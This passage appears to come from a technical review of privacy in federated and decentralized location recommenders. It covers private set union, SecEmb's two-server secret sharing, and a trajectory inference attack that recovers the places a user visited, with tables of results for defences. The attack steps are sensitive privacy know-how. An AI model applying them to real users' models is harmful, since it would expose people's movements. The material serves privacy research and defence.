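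In the last setting, every phone requests all the rows on the combined list. This is as private as sending the whole table under secure aggregation, and it cut traffic by 80% in the Taobao tests with 100 clients. The saving depends on how much of the table the list leaves out. If 400 phones need 29 rows each, the list contains at most 11,600 of Tokyo's 67,124 places, but it could easily include most of the city's 3,021 cells. The method in *Private Federated Submodel Learning via Private Set Union* (2023) also reveals only the combined list.

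Mai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SecEmb*, hide the requests completely by using two servers that must not cooperate. Suppose a phone wants the second of three rows, whose values are 5, 8 and 3. It splits the selection (0, 1, 0) into two random-looking parts:

| | Part of the selection | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server | (4, 7, 2) | 4 × 5 + 7 × 8 + 2 × 3 | 82 |
| Second server | (−4, −6, −2) | −4 × 5 − 6 × 8 − 2 × 3 | −74 |

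The phone adds the results and gets 8, but neither server can tell which row it requested. *SecEmb* compresses the long selections into short keys and uses the same idea in reverse for uploads. Each server adds up its parts of all the phones' updates, and the servers combine only the totals. If the servers collude, they can read every request.

The method doesn't reduce accuracy, and it shrinks uploads more when the table has more rows. For a simple recommender with 93,386 businesses from Yelp, the upload fell from 47.81 to 0.52 megabytes. Mai and colleagues also tested models that predict a user's next item, a task close to next-location prediction. Uploads shrank by a factor of only 4 to 5 with 3,883 films, roughly the number of cells in Tokyo, but by a factor of over 2,300 with 9.3 million Amazon products. The servers still obtain the total for every row, so a place with one visitor remains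 visible unless the servers add noise to their parts before combining them.

Both designs rely on each phone changing only a few rows, but training with PMF's default output changes all of them. To use either one, PMF would have to compare the true next location with a few random wrong ones during training, as DeepMove does. The phone would then need the rows for those wrong locations too.

### Learning from similar users without a central trainer

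Some recommenders send no updates to a server. *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two such designs, in which phones learn from groups of similar users. In DCLR, the phones send each other their model parameters. In MAC, they send only their models' predictions for a public set of anonymous trajectories, so phones can use models of different sizes.

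The attacker is now another user, who wants to know which places a member of the group has visited:

1. If the phones share only predictions, the attacker trains a copy of the target's model that gives the same predictions.
2. The attacker looks for parts of the city where the location embeddings have moved furthest from their starting values, and searches only there.
3. For each place in those areas, the attacker feeds the model five anonymous public trajectories that include it. A small neural network judges from the average output whether the target has been there.

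The third step uses the fact that a visit also affects the embeddings of related places. The researchers tested the attack on check-ins from New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, using STAN as the predictor. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so unlike PMF's risk score it penalises wrongly marked places:

| Attack | DCLR, Foursquare | DCLR, Weeplace | MAC, Foursquare | MAC, Weeplace |
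|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attack that compares embeddings | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| New attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Picking places at random scored 0.04 and 0.08 against DCLR. Sharing predictions instead of parameters therefore reduced the leak only slightly. Despite its name, the attack recovers a set of places but not their order or times. The attacker had 15% of the check-in sequences from the same dataset, chosen to cover every place, which a real attacker might not have.

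Long and colleagues first tried adding random noise to the models before sharing. They measured accuracy by how often the true next place ranked in the top ten against the 200 nearest unvisited places, where guessing would give 5%. These are the Foursquare results:

| Noise | DCLR: attack F1 | DCLR: accuracy | MAC: attack F1 | MAC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
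| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The researchers conclude that noise is ineffective unless it ruins the recommendations. Their DCLR results support this, but with MAC, noise of 0.01 nearly halved the attack's score and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the Weeplace data, the same noise reduced the attack's score against MAC from 0.54 to 0.32 and MAC's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.43. The researchers call the method local differential privacy but give no ε.

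Their own defence protects only places that the user marks as sensitive. While the phone trains its predictor, it also trains a copy of the attacker. It adjusts the predictor until the attacker finds a sensitive place no more likely to have been visited than five random unrelated ones, then improves the attacker and repeats. The alternative in this table simply resets the sensitive places' embeddings to their starting values. The results are for DCLR on Foursquare, and F1 covers only the sensitive places:

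| Sensitive places | New defence: attack F1 | New defence: accuracy | Reset: attack F1 | Reset: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Resetting one embedding leaves traces of the visit in related places. The new defence removes most of these traces, but with 20 sensitive places, accuracy is 18% lower than without a defence. The defence also leaves all the other places exposed, and because it is trained against one attacker, it may not stop a different kind of attack.

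Secure aggregation can also work between peers. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adapts the pairwise masks and key shares of Bonawitz and colleagues to training without a server. Group size matters more here because every member who sees the sum can subtract their own contribution. In a group of two, that reveals the other person's update exactly. In a group of three, it leaves the sum of the updates from the other two people, who were grouped because their habits are similar.
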